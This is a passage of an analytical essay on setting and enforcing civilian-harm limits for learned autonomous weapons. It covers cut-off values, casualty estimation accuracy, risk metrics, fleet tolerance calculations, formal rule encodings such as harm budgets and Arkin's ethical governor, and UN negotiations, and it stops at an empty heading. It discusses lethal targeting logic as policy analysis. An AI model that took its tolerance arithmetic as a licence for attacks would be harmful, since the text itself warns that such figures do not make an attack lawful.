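The trade publication Defense Daily traced the cut-off to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. An armed Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four other people. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, said the military was sure they were bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command stopped the shot because nobody could prove it. Some months later, the command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said lawyers and commanders both knew from these numbers that "this is where we have a tolerance for it".

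The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten cited limits of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. When he needed authority for 15, he called General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, who he said agreed "100 times out of 100". If senior officers always waive the limit, it mostly serves to record who made the decision.

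The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not found them effective or useful. Some officers had disliked them for years. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against Islamic State, which gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the cut-offs because they forced commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is lower. That is plausible, but commanders may also choose lower cut-offs for campaigns that are less dangerous to civilians anyway.

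Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003, said the military hardly ever compared predicted deaths with actual deaths, so nobody could tell whether a cut-off of five kept deaths to five. The same criticism applies to learned weapons, because a tolerance is only as useful as the evidence that the weapon meets it.

### How accurate the estimates are

No published statistic shows how far collateral damage estimates differ from actual harm. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduces casualties, because many other things affect them. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics were practical and necessary, because researchers had observed differences between predicted and actual harm. He seems right. An estimate can be well or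 badly calibrated whatever the enemy does, and checking it only requires comparing the prediction with a count of the actual harm.

Counting civilian casualties is the difficult part. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) is an independent review that Congress commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to the review, commanders have been required since 2019 to assess collateral damage after a strike, and analysts compare the result with the estimate made beforehand. But the assessment often relies on video from the air. The review cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which video assessments missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

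Military records miss some kinds of civilian casualties more often than others. An earlier Joint Staff review looked at 191 incidents in Iraq and Syria in which the military accepted that civilians had been harmed. Military sources had helped identify all but 23 of these incidents, yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sensors are good at detecting a few casualties in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse when an air strike collapses a building on the people inside. Estimates checked against such a record would look most accurate where the worst errors occur.

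The 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa shows how large the uncertainty can be. The American-led coalition accepted responsibility for 240 civilian casualties, while a group of non-governmental organisations estimated between 774 and 1,600. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), a second RAND report blamed the casualties mainly on conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence. It found that planners had considered the risk to civilians but had not done enough to reduce it.

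### A correct target and current data

Collateral damage estimation assumes that the target has been correctly identified, so it does not count the people inside a wrongly identified one. But a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction says that operational feedback indicates "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

The estimate also depends on current information about buildings and the people in them. Garlasco recalled using old census figures for Iraq. In Minab, better evidence was easy to find. According to Just Security, by 2016 the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Under the 2015 rules, an analyst who cannot find imagery less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the additional risk. Amnesty International's satellite image from December 2025 would have been recent enough,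 but fresh imagery helps only if someone checks the database entry against it.

The method also leaves out malfunctions, secondary explosions, and passing cars and pedestrians whose presence planners cannot predict. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one bomb on a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers. More than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were sheltering inside. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike if he had known. No cut-off could have prevented this strike, because a cut-off applies only to the deaths planners expect.

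Autonomous weapons add a further difficulty because analysts do not know at launch where the target will be. The 2015 edition offers a partial solution for moving targets. An analyst can draw a boundary around each nearby civilian building, rather than around the target, and treat any strike inside those boundaries as high risk. This could help limit incidental harm near buildings, but it would not protect a bus that the weapon mistakes for an armoured vehicle on an open road.

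### Four measures of harm

McNerney and colleagues define civilian harm to include deaths, injuries, and damage to buildings and infrastructure. An authority that wants to limit all of these must first choose how to summarise them. The comparison here uses deaths because they are usually the least ambiguous, but any count of harm raises the same problems.

The four hypothetical weapons in the table each kill 500 civilians in 10,000 engagements. The patterns are long-run averages, and the threshold for a catastrophe is again ten deaths.

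| Weapon | Pattern in 10,000 engagements | Average deaths per engagement | Catastrophic engagements | Average deaths in the worst 1% | Deaths in the worst engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 kill one civilian each | 0.05 | None | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 10 kill 40 each, 100 kill one each | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 | 40 |
| C | One kills 200, 300 kill one each | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 200 |
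| D | 50 kill nine each, 50 kill one each | 0.05 | None | 5.0 | 9 |

*Average deaths per engagement* counts every death equally and rewards any change that prevents one. It is also easy to compare across weapons. But it makes these four look identical, and a short record can badly misstate it if most deaths come from rare events. The American record in Yemen in 2025 was of this kind. Three strikes accounted for all 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon confirmed for that year, with tolls of 5, 80 and 68, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The two largest tolls were among the highest that the United States has officially recognised in recent history, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) observed. The Pentagon had confirmed one death for 2023 and two for 2024. American forces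 were fighting much less in those years, but even so, nobody could have forecast the tolls of 2025 by averaging them. (The 2025 total may itself be too low. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and Airwars counted at least 258 possible deaths.)

Developers can reduce the *probability of a catastrophic engagement* by preventing the bus strike, even if they do nothing about smaller errors. Testers using this measure need only decide whether each simulated or real engagement reached the threshold, without estimating the exact toll. But the measure ignores differences between tolls on the same side of the threshold. Weapon D scores perfectly although it kills nine people on fifty separate occasions, and a toll of 200 from weapon C counts the same as a toll of ten. A hard threshold also gives an armed force a reason to dispute a tenth death, because that death would make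 the engagement count as catastrophic.

*Expected shortfall* is the average harm in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent, so it does reflect how bad those cases are. It gives designers a reason to make failures less deadly as well as rarer, for example by using a smaller warhead. But changing the fraction can reverse the ranking of weapons. Weapon D is the worst of the four over the worst 1 percent of engagements, while weapon C is far worse over the worst 1 in 10,000. Expected shortfall also requires estimates of death tolls in events that testers may never have seen.

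*Harm over a campaign* is the total across all engagements, and it comes closest to what a civilian population experiences. It is the only one of the four measures that improves when a commander uses the weapon less. If a new munition halves average deaths per engagement but is so cheap that the army uses it four times as often, twice as many civilians will die even though the average has improved. However, a campaign total does not show whether the deaths came from one disaster or hundreds of small errors, and engineers cannot predict it without knowing how commanders will use the weapon.

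A sensible authority would use more than one of these measures. It could limit the probability of catastrophe, cap average deaths so that it does not approve a weapon like D, and review total deaths as the campaign goes on. For a weapon with a high hit rate, the probability of catastrophe is the best measure to start with, because catastrophe is the failure that is hardest to detect from the hit rate.

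### A tolerance for a fleet

Consider a fleet of learned autonomous weapons that attack only military vehicles and will carry out 10,000 engagements in total. The responsible authority accepts a 10 percent chance that at least one of those engagements will kill ten or more civilians. The 10 percent figure is illustrative.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe in one engagement. If it is the same each time and engagements are independent, the chance of completing all 10,000 without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The authority wants that chance to be at least 90 percent:

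(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.9, so *p* ≤ 1 − 0.9^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0000105.

The tolerance is therefore about 1.05 catastrophes per 100,000 engagements, or one in 95,000. For a fleet of any realistic size, the tolerance is close to 0.105 divided by the number of engagements. Weapon B in the table has a catastrophe rate about 95 times the tolerance. Weapon C, with one catastrophe in 10,000 engagements, has a rate about nine times the tolerance and would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe over the life of the fleet.

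The permitted rate changes greatly with the size of the fleet and the risk the authority will accept:

| Total engagements | 1% chance of any catastrophe | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 99,500 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 995,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 14,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 9.95 million | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 144,000 |

An army can exceed its tolerance by using a weapon in more engagements, even if the software stays the same. If the weapon just meets the limit for 10,000 engagements and the army then buys and uses enough munitions for 100,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 10 to 65 percent. The same happens if the authority renews its approval for another 10,000 engagements nine times and assesses each period separately. An approval should therefore expire once the fleet has carried out the approved number of engagements.

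The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that engagements are independent. There might instead be a 10 percent chance that every copy of the model shares a hidden flaw that will cause 20 catastrophes, and a 90 percent chance that the fleet causes none. The chance of any catastrophe is still 10 percent, so the fleet meets its tolerance. But the average number of catastrophes is two, compared with about 0.1 when engagements are independent, and the average rate is one in 5,000 engagements. A limit on the chance of *any* catastrophe doesn't account for how many occur. The authority can address this by also limiting total deaths and by arranging to stop the fleet after the first catastrophe, if somebody detects it.

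### Whether any error rate is acceptable

An authority that sets a tolerance of 10 percent accepts in advance some chance of killing a busload of people. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend the idea of tolerable reliability in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). No engineered product works perfectly, and societies accept many at some stated level of risk. American aviation regulators, for example, ask manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Simpson and Müller argue that some autonomous weapons could be permissible on similar terms if they redistribute the risks of war fairly. They also argue that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

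The fairness condition is hard to meet. Unlike airline passengers, who choose to fly and benefit from the flight, commuters on a bus in a war zone never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the weapon. The authority that sets the tolerance may be attacking their country. An army could replace its pilots with autonomous weapons and save more of its own people than the number of civilians it kills, yet still treat those civilians unfairly. At a minimum, a fair tolerance seems to require that civilians face no more danger from the autonomous weapon than from whatever the army would otherwise use.

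In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers in some situations, because they don't need to fire first to protect themselves and don't panic or seek revenge. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, insisting that it be perfect would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a strong argument, and anyone who rejects it needs to justify those additional deaths.

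But it requires a human baseline, which is poorly known. In Raqqa, the highest count of casualties is nearly seven times the coalition's. A weapon with detailed logs could look several times more dangerous than a human crew only because investigators found more of its victims. Human forces also differ from one another. After an Israeli strike on Jabalia in Gaza, Lattimer (2023) judged in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times greater than that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. A machine could improve on one army's record and still be worse than another's. Comparing averages could also favour a machine that makes fewer small errors than soldiers do but is much more likely to kill forty people at once.

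In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque starts from the individual killing. He asks how certain soldiers must be that someone is a combatant before they use deadly force, and how much risk they must take themselves to avoid a mistake. He argues that soldiers can't settle this just by balancing military gains against expected civilian losses, because they also need a minimum level of confidence about the person they are about to kill. If each of ten men in a field has a 70 percent chance of being a fighter, an attack on all ten would kill three civilians on average. Those deaths would not be incidental, even though a commander might think killing seven fighters justified them, because the attacker would have aimed at each civilian on fairly weak evidence.

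A fleet-wide tolerance cannot enforce Haque's minimum. A weapon could stay below one catastrophe in 95,000 engagements while regularly attacking cars that have a 40 percent chance of being civilian, because few cars hold ten people. An authority that accepts his argument would need a separate limit on the share of attacks that hit civilians, and would have to apply it in each situation the weapon encounters. Otherwise, easy identifications could keep the average low even if the weapon often attacked civilians in doubtful cases.

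Many military lawyers object to fixed numbers because proportionality is a judgement about one attack at a time. One civilian death may be excessive if the target is an empty lorry, while thirty may not be if the target is someone about to order a massacre. Gersten therefore criticised cut-off values as an attempt to quantify a judgement that commanders have to make amid "fog and friction". The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction also states that collateral damage estimates are only one input to a commander's decision.

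This is a good reason not to treat a tolerance as permission. A weapon that meets the figure of one in 95,000 can still carry out an unlawful attack, and its commander cannot excuse that attack by pointing to the fleet's record. But the objection does not rule out a ceiling that applies in addition to the law. McNerney and colleagues found that American forces often operate under policies stricter than the law requires, and the cut-off values were one such policy. The objection also matters little for misidentification, where there is no military advantage to weigh. Whoever approves the weapon still has to decide how much risk of such a mistake to accept, since the risk remains even if they refuse to name a number.

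The ICRC's *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of their error rate. It gives practical reasons and an ethical one, that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. The ethical argument would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone, so test results cannot refute it. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons that attack tanks or radars under strict limits, but those weapons can mistake a bus for a tank. An authority that adopted the ban in full would still have to decide how often it would accept such mistakes.

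## Writing limits on civilian harm as rules a machine can follow

Before a weapon can apply a tolerance of one catastrophe in 95,000 engagements to a vehicle its camera picks up, somebody has to translate that limit into conditions that software can evaluate in flight, such as "the target lies inside this area" or "the score for armoured vehicle is at least 0.95". A rule protects civilians only as far as the machine can determine whether the rule's conditions hold. Some conditions need only a clock, others need the weapon to recognise things, and a few refer to facts that no sensor records.

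### Constraints, from easiest to hardest to check

A weapon can check limits on area, duration and number of engagements without recognising anything. It reads its position from its navigation system and the time from a clock, and it counts its attacks. Engineers fix the explosive effect when they choose the warhead. In 2023, the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). A later working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also covered the number of engagements and ways to deactivate the weapon.

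These simple limits can cap deaths however badly the classifier performs. Suppose a commander may launch four munitions, and each warhead could kill at most 12 people even in a dense crowd. The explosions could then directly kill at most 48 people. If each warhead could kill at most nine, no single explosion could directly reach the ten-death threshold. The cap excludes deaths from indirect effects, such as a bus crashing after a hit or the detonation of explosives stored in a building, as in Mosul. An enemy who sends false navigation signals can also lure the weapon out of its permitted area while its own position reading still places it inside.

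A lawyer can partly check a limit on target type before launch, by confirming that the list of permitted types contains only, say, tanks and radars. The classifier then determines whether the object in front of the weapon is one of those types. A radar that emits a known signal is usually easier to recognise than a tank under a tree.

Earlier drafts of the expert group's text limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC recommends. The July 2026 draft dropped this restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. An inspector could check compliance with much of that ban by examining target profiles, without having to determine whether the weapon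 can tell a soldier from a civilian. The ICRC was still calling for the ban after the November conference, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

To avoid striking protected places, the weapon compares the target's coordinates with a map. The comparison is easy, but the map may be wrong. In Minab, the database still listed a school as part of a military base. A map also omits ambulances, field hospitals that have just moved, and a barn where villagers are sheltering.

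A cap on predicted civilian casualties, like the old American cut-off values, is even harder, because the weapon has to make the prediction itself. Seconds after finding a target, it would have to estimate how many people are inside buildings and vehicles that its camera cannot see into.

The duty to hold fire in doubt can be written as a rule that the weapon attacks only if the probability that the target is military exceeds some threshold. A classifier's score can overstate that probability when military targets are rarer in the field than they were in testing. For example, a score of 0.99 that is accurate in a test where half the vehicles are military means a probability of only 50 percent on a road where one vehicle in 100 is.

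The score may not be accurate even in the test. Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident, meaning that their scores were higher than the share of answers they got right. A classifier may also give a high score to a kind of vehicle that was not in its training data, because it can choose only among the categories it was trained on. A weapon's classifier may therefore give a high score in cases where a person would hesitate.

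### What the United Nations expert group agreed

The elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 are the closest thing to an internationally agreed list of such constraints. According to the chair's summary, recorded in a United Nations transcript, they characterise these weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and set out related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgement, and describe how people exercise them. Other measures cover accountability and reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood".

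The July draft contained more requirements that an engineer could test. According to the ICRC, it required developers to test weapons in realistic and variable environments, and to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The final version removes all references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption.

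The loss of the word "reliable" matters most to anyone who has to set a numerical limit, because engineers can attach a failure rate to reliability. It is much less clear what would count as failing a requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects. For example, an operator could understand that a weapon will mistake one bus in a thousand for a troop carrier, but that understanding would not limit the error rate.

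States also read the requirement for human control differently. Turkey said before the adoption that the text neither rules out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being" nor requires constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, the limits a commander enters before launch would supply much of the control. Russia wants each state to decide the forms and methods of control for itself. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The group has until 2028 to recommend what legal form an instrument should take, according to Anews, and in the meantime national authorities have to choose the numerical limits.

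### A rule about places and times

Engineers use *temporal logic* to state what must be true at every moment of a system's operation, or in what order events may happen. A rule against attacking inside a protected zone can be written

**G** ¬(*A* ∧ *Z*).

**G** means "at every time step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". *A* is true when the weapon is attacking, and *Z* is true when its aim point lies inside a protected zone. The formula means that the weapon never attacks a point inside a protected zone.

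To use this notation, engineers have to decide what each symbol refers to, and a mistake can permit the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If *Z* covers only the hospital's walls, the rule permits a strike on a lorry parked against them, so *Z* needs a margin for the blast and for the weapon's usual error. *A* has to stay true until impact. If it is true only at release, the munition can follow a lorry through the hospital gate without breaking the rule.

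Temporal logic can also describe sequences, such as "after an abort signal, do not attack until a person authorises it again". Such rules suit software because a program either follows them or breaks them, and engineers can sometimes prove that it follows them. But the proof concerns the value of *Z* inside the computer. If the map omits the hospital, *Z* is false even when the weapon aims at the hospital, and the weapon can destroy it without breaking the rule.

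### A rule about probability

A *chance constraint* limits how likely a bad outcome may be:

P(*H* > *h*) ≤ *p*.

*H* is the number of civilians killed in an engagement, which is unknown in advance. P stands for probability, *h* is the largest toll that does not count as a violation, and *p* is the highest acceptable probability that *H* exceeds *h*. For the fleet with a 10 percent tolerance over 10,000 engagements, *h* is 9 and *p* is about 0.0000105.

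The formula doesn't specify the circumstances over which to calculate P. If P is an average over all engagements, many attacks in empty desert can offset a few in a town. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is zero in the desert and 1 in 1,000 in the town. A fleet that carries out 1 percent of its engagements in the town has an average rate of 1 in 100,000, which satisfies the constraint, but the rate in the town is about 95 times the limit. An authority that wants to protect the town's residents has to apply the constraint separately to each kind of place.

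The chance constraint works better as a requirement on the whole system, which testers assess before fielding, than as a check the weapon runs before every attack. To run that check, the weapon would need to distinguish a risk of 1 in 95,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000, in seconds, from a few images. An error of just one percentage point in a classifier's scores is far larger than the difference between those risks.

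### A harm budget, and why a penalty is different

A weapon that makes a series of choices, such as where to search and whether to wait, needs a rule covering the whole series. A *constrained Markov decision process* provides one. It describes a mission as a sequence of situations in which the system chooses an action and receives some mission value, and in which each action may also cause harm. The designer looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that solves

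maximise E[Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *B*.

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the action that π chooses. *r* gives the mission value of that action and *c* gives the civilian harm it causes. Σ sums each over the mission, E averages over everything that might happen under π, and *B* is the harm budget.

Many designers would do something simpler and subtract a penalty for harm from the reward:

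maximise E[Σ (*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − λ*c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))].

λ (lambda) is the weight given to one civilian death, in units of mission value. The two versions can produce the same behaviour at first and different behaviour later. Suppose a force expects 300 opportunities to attack over a campaign, and these fall into three kinds.

| Kind of opportunity | Number | Mission value of each | Expected civilian deaths from each |
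|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated vehicle | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Vehicle on a country road | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Vehicle in a town | 100 | 3 | 0.3 |

With a penalty of 50 per death, the software attacks the isolated vehicles and those on country roads. It leaves the vehicles in the town alone because each attack would gain 3 but incur a penalty of 15. The expected toll is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 deaths. A harm budget of 2.1 produces the same choices.

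Then an offensive begins, and commanders raise the value of the vehicles in the town from 3 to 18. Under the penalty rule, each attack there now gains 18 in mission value and still incurs a penalty of 15, so the new plan includes all 100 of them. Expected deaths rise from 2.1 to 32.1, although nobody has decided to accept more civilian deaths. Under the budget, the software still attacks only the isolated and country-road vehicles, because these bring more mission value for each expected death and use up the entire allowance. The penalty rule accepts any amount of harm if the target is valuable enough, whereas exceeding the current budget requires someone to change *B*, and that person can be asked to explain the decision.

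Penalties are also easy to get wrong in code. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, describes a small robot that Vanderelst and Winfield built to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Its software predicted the consequences of each plan and gave a large negative value to human injury and a smaller one to damage to the robot. Nallur calls the result extremely fragile, because even a typing error in the values could reverse the robot's priorities.

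A budget limits the average number of deaths, so a plan with a 1 percent chance of killing 210 people and no other risk would meet a budget of 2.1. The designer can deal with this by adding a chance constraint. A harder problem is that the optimal policy will keep adding risky attacks until it reaches the budget, as long as each one adds any mission value. The law requires attackers to minimise incidental harm even when the expected toll is low, so a budget can only supplement that duty.

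Learning algorithms also do not always stay within the budgets their designers set. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared several, using simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep each update close to the limit, often exceeded it. A simpler method, which raises the penalty during training whenever the robot causes too much harm, kept to the limit more reliably. The simulator recorded exactly when the robot touched a hazard, but a weapon's designers have to write *c* themselves. If *c* counts only people the sensors detect, the budget does not cover anyone hidden inside a bus.

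### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put such rules into a weapon is the *ethical governor*, which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It turns sensor readings into logical statements, such as "the target is at a cemetery", and compares them with a stored set of prohibitions and obligations that people derived from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the attack only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it, so the weapon holds fire by default.

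If the attack passes, a second stage searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that achieves the military purpose with acceptable collateral damage. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack. The wider design includes an "ethical adaptor", which withdraws weapons that cause more harm than predicted, and a component that makes an operator take explicit responsibility for a mission.

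Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation of an armed drone. One scenario was based on a reported incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces held fire on Taliban fighters who had gathered for a funeral. The simulated drone found the fighters, and the governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. In another, the software chose a weapon and firing position to limit damage to nearby buildings.

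The demonstration showed that a program can apply rules like these once it has the relevant facts. But the simulation supplied those facts, including that the people were enemy fighters and that the place was a cemetery. Humans also had to decide how much collateral damage was acceptable for each level of military necessity, which is most of the proportionality judgement. Nallur notes that constraints can guarantee that a system never enters a forbidden state, but doubts that this helps with the central legal rules, and thinks no known governor could determine whether an attack is proportionate.

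### Minimally just AI

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a much less ambitious approach than Arkin's. They call his approach "maximally just" because the machine would have to work out whether the whole attack is lawful. Their *minimally just* AI only detects clear signs that an attack should stop, such as a red cross, a protected site or a basic signal of surrender, and then makes the weapon hold fire or steer away. People remain responsible for choosing the target.

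Since the software can only prevent attacks, adding it to an existing weapon should not create new victims. If it fails to detect the red cross on an ambulance, the ambulance is in no more danger than it would be without the software. But the software can cause harm indirectly if planners check targets less carefully because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, as some military personnel reportedly expected of Maven.

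Scholz and Galliott argued for this design without testing a complete weapon. They concluded that the lives it might save outweigh the risks that an enemy could fool the software or paint red crosses on its tanks. Their conclusion seems right for a cheap addition to a weapon that an army would use anyway. But the software would not make a learned autonomous weapon safe, because most civilians, like the commuters on the bus, carry no protective sign and would get no protection from it. If 5 percent of wrongly attacked vehicles bear an emblem and the software recognises 80 percent of those emblems, it prevents only 4 percent of the wrongful attacks.

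### From legal rules to legal questions

Other researchers have tried to express more of the law in logic. In *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), Zurek, Mohajeriparizi, Kwik and van Engers built and tested a formal model of a controller that checks whether a military device's plans comply with the law. Any such model needs a scale for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the treaty does not provide one.

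A 2026 project leaves the comparison to people. UNODA reports that UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has prepared a field manual of realistic scenarios for using autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Each scenario comes with questions to guide a legal analysis. Delegates to the expert group could discuss different scenarios at four workshops between 31 August and 3 September.

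Engineers cannot turn a list of questions into software, but they could use the scenarios as test cases. If a panel of military lawyers agrees that an attack would be unlawful but the formal rules permit it, the rules are wrong. Disagreement among the lawyers is also useful, because it shows engineers before they write any code that the case is not ready to be automated.

### Facts that sensors do not record

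The main objection to all these methods is that the law refers to things a camera cannot measure. Civilian status depends partly on what a person does and which organisation they belong to. Surrender depends on what a person is trying to communicate. Military advantage depends on the attacker's own plans, so a bridge may be worth destroying one day and not the next, although it looks the same. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against substituting statistical inference for these judgements. The warning concerns decision-support systems, but it applies more strongly to a weapon that attacks without anyone reviewing its output.

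Suppose an army disregards the ICRC's advice and lets a weapon attack people. Its rule permits an attack if all of these conditions hold:

- the weapon is inside its permitted area and hours
- the classifier gives a score of at least 0.95 that a person is carrying a firearm
- the person is close to a vehicle that the classifier identifies as military
- the weapon detects no protected place or other person within reach of the blast.

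The camera picks up a man with a long object next to an armoured vehicle, and all four conditions are met. If the object is an irrigation pipe, the system has made an ordinary classification error, which engineers could make rarer with better cameras and more training data.

But the object might really be a rifle. The man could be a herder who carries it against thieves and has stopped to look at an abandoned vehicle. He could also be a soldier walking out to surrender, or one so badly wounded that he is using the rifle as a crutch. The law protects the herder because he is a civilian taking no part in the fighting. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is incapacitated by wounds, as long as he commits no hostile act. In each case, even if the weapon measures everything correctly and follows its rule, the rule permits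 an attack on someone the law protects.

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999 would not help, because it would only require higher confidence that the rifle is a rifle. Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem either. If the testers labelled the images "armed person near a military vehicle", they would mark the attack on the herder as correct.

Designers could add conditions for raised hands, a limp or a white cloth. Each would save some people, but would still use a visible sign to infer a person's intentions or health. According to *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, the Group of 10, a bloc of states in the United Nations talks, argued that recognising surrender requires an understanding of cultural nuance that biometric markers fail to capture.

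More training cannot help a weapon distinguish between two people who look the same to its sensors. If a fighter and a herder produce identical images, any fixed rule based only on those images must treat them identically, so the weapon attacks both or neither. If 30 percent of the people who look like this are civilians, 30 percent of the attacks on this group will hit civilians. The weapon can do better only by getting more information, such as by watching longer, or by not attacking anyone in the group.

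People make the same mistakes. In Baghdad in July 2007, an American helicopter crew mistook a Reuters photographer's long-lens camera for a rocket launcher and killed him and others. The crew, too, could see him only through a camera. Human soldiers' advantage over machines is therefore smaller than critics sometimes suggest, particularly when the soldiers fire from a distance. But unlike a weapon with a fixed rule, which has only the responses its designers gave it, people can recognise that a situation is strange and seek information that nobody planned for, such as by calling a unit that passed through the village that morning.

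### Narrow targets and empty areas

The best reply is to use these weapons where such judgements hardly arise. A ship's defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles does not have to recognise surrender, and a weapon that attacks an air-defence radar in open desert with nobody nearby does not have to judge anyone's intentions. For this reason, the ICRC prefers targets that are military objects by nature. In its 2021 position, it also suggested confining autonomous weapons to situations where civilians are absent. With these limits, a person makes most of the legal judgement before launch, and the machine has a simpler recognition task.

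The simpler task can still go wrong. A weapon limited to tanks must tell a tank from a tractor, and the limit does not make it any better at doing so. A tank may also have changed since the commander authorised attacks on tanks. Its crew may be surrendering, or it may be a burnt-out wreck with children playing on it. And if a working tank stands beside an occupied house, identifying it as a military target does not establish whether the expected deaths in the house would be excessive.

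Civilians can enter an empty area after launch, so a rule that requires the area to be empty relies on a forecast. Limiting the attack to a short time and a small area reduces the risk, as does a sensor that aborts the attack if it detects any person. Such a sensor has a much easier task because it doesn't have to tell civilians from fighters, but it can still miss people inside vehicles or under trees. The enemy can also move its radars into towns, where the rule would forbid an attack. The attacking army then has to give up those targets or loosen the rule.

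That choice limits how much the reply can justify. Navies can use missile defences at sea for decades without encountering civilian road traffic. Armies fight over roads and towns, and the targets they most want to attack are often lorries, buildings and people, whose status depends on how they are used or what they are doing. A good safety record against ships and radars would provide little evidence that a weapon with that wider target list is safe. An authority that approves the narrow version should therefore treat any addition to the target list, or any move into a populated area, as a new weapon that needs its own evidence.

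## How many tests a claim about a rare failure needs

The most direct way to check a tolerance is to run trials and count the failures. In the running example, the authority accepts a 10 percent chance of any catastrophe over 10,000 engagements, so the fleet's catastrophe rate can be at most 1.05 per 100,000 engagements. Showing that a weapon meets this limit takes about 284,000 trials without a catastrophe, and many more if the trials resemble one another.

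### A record with no failures

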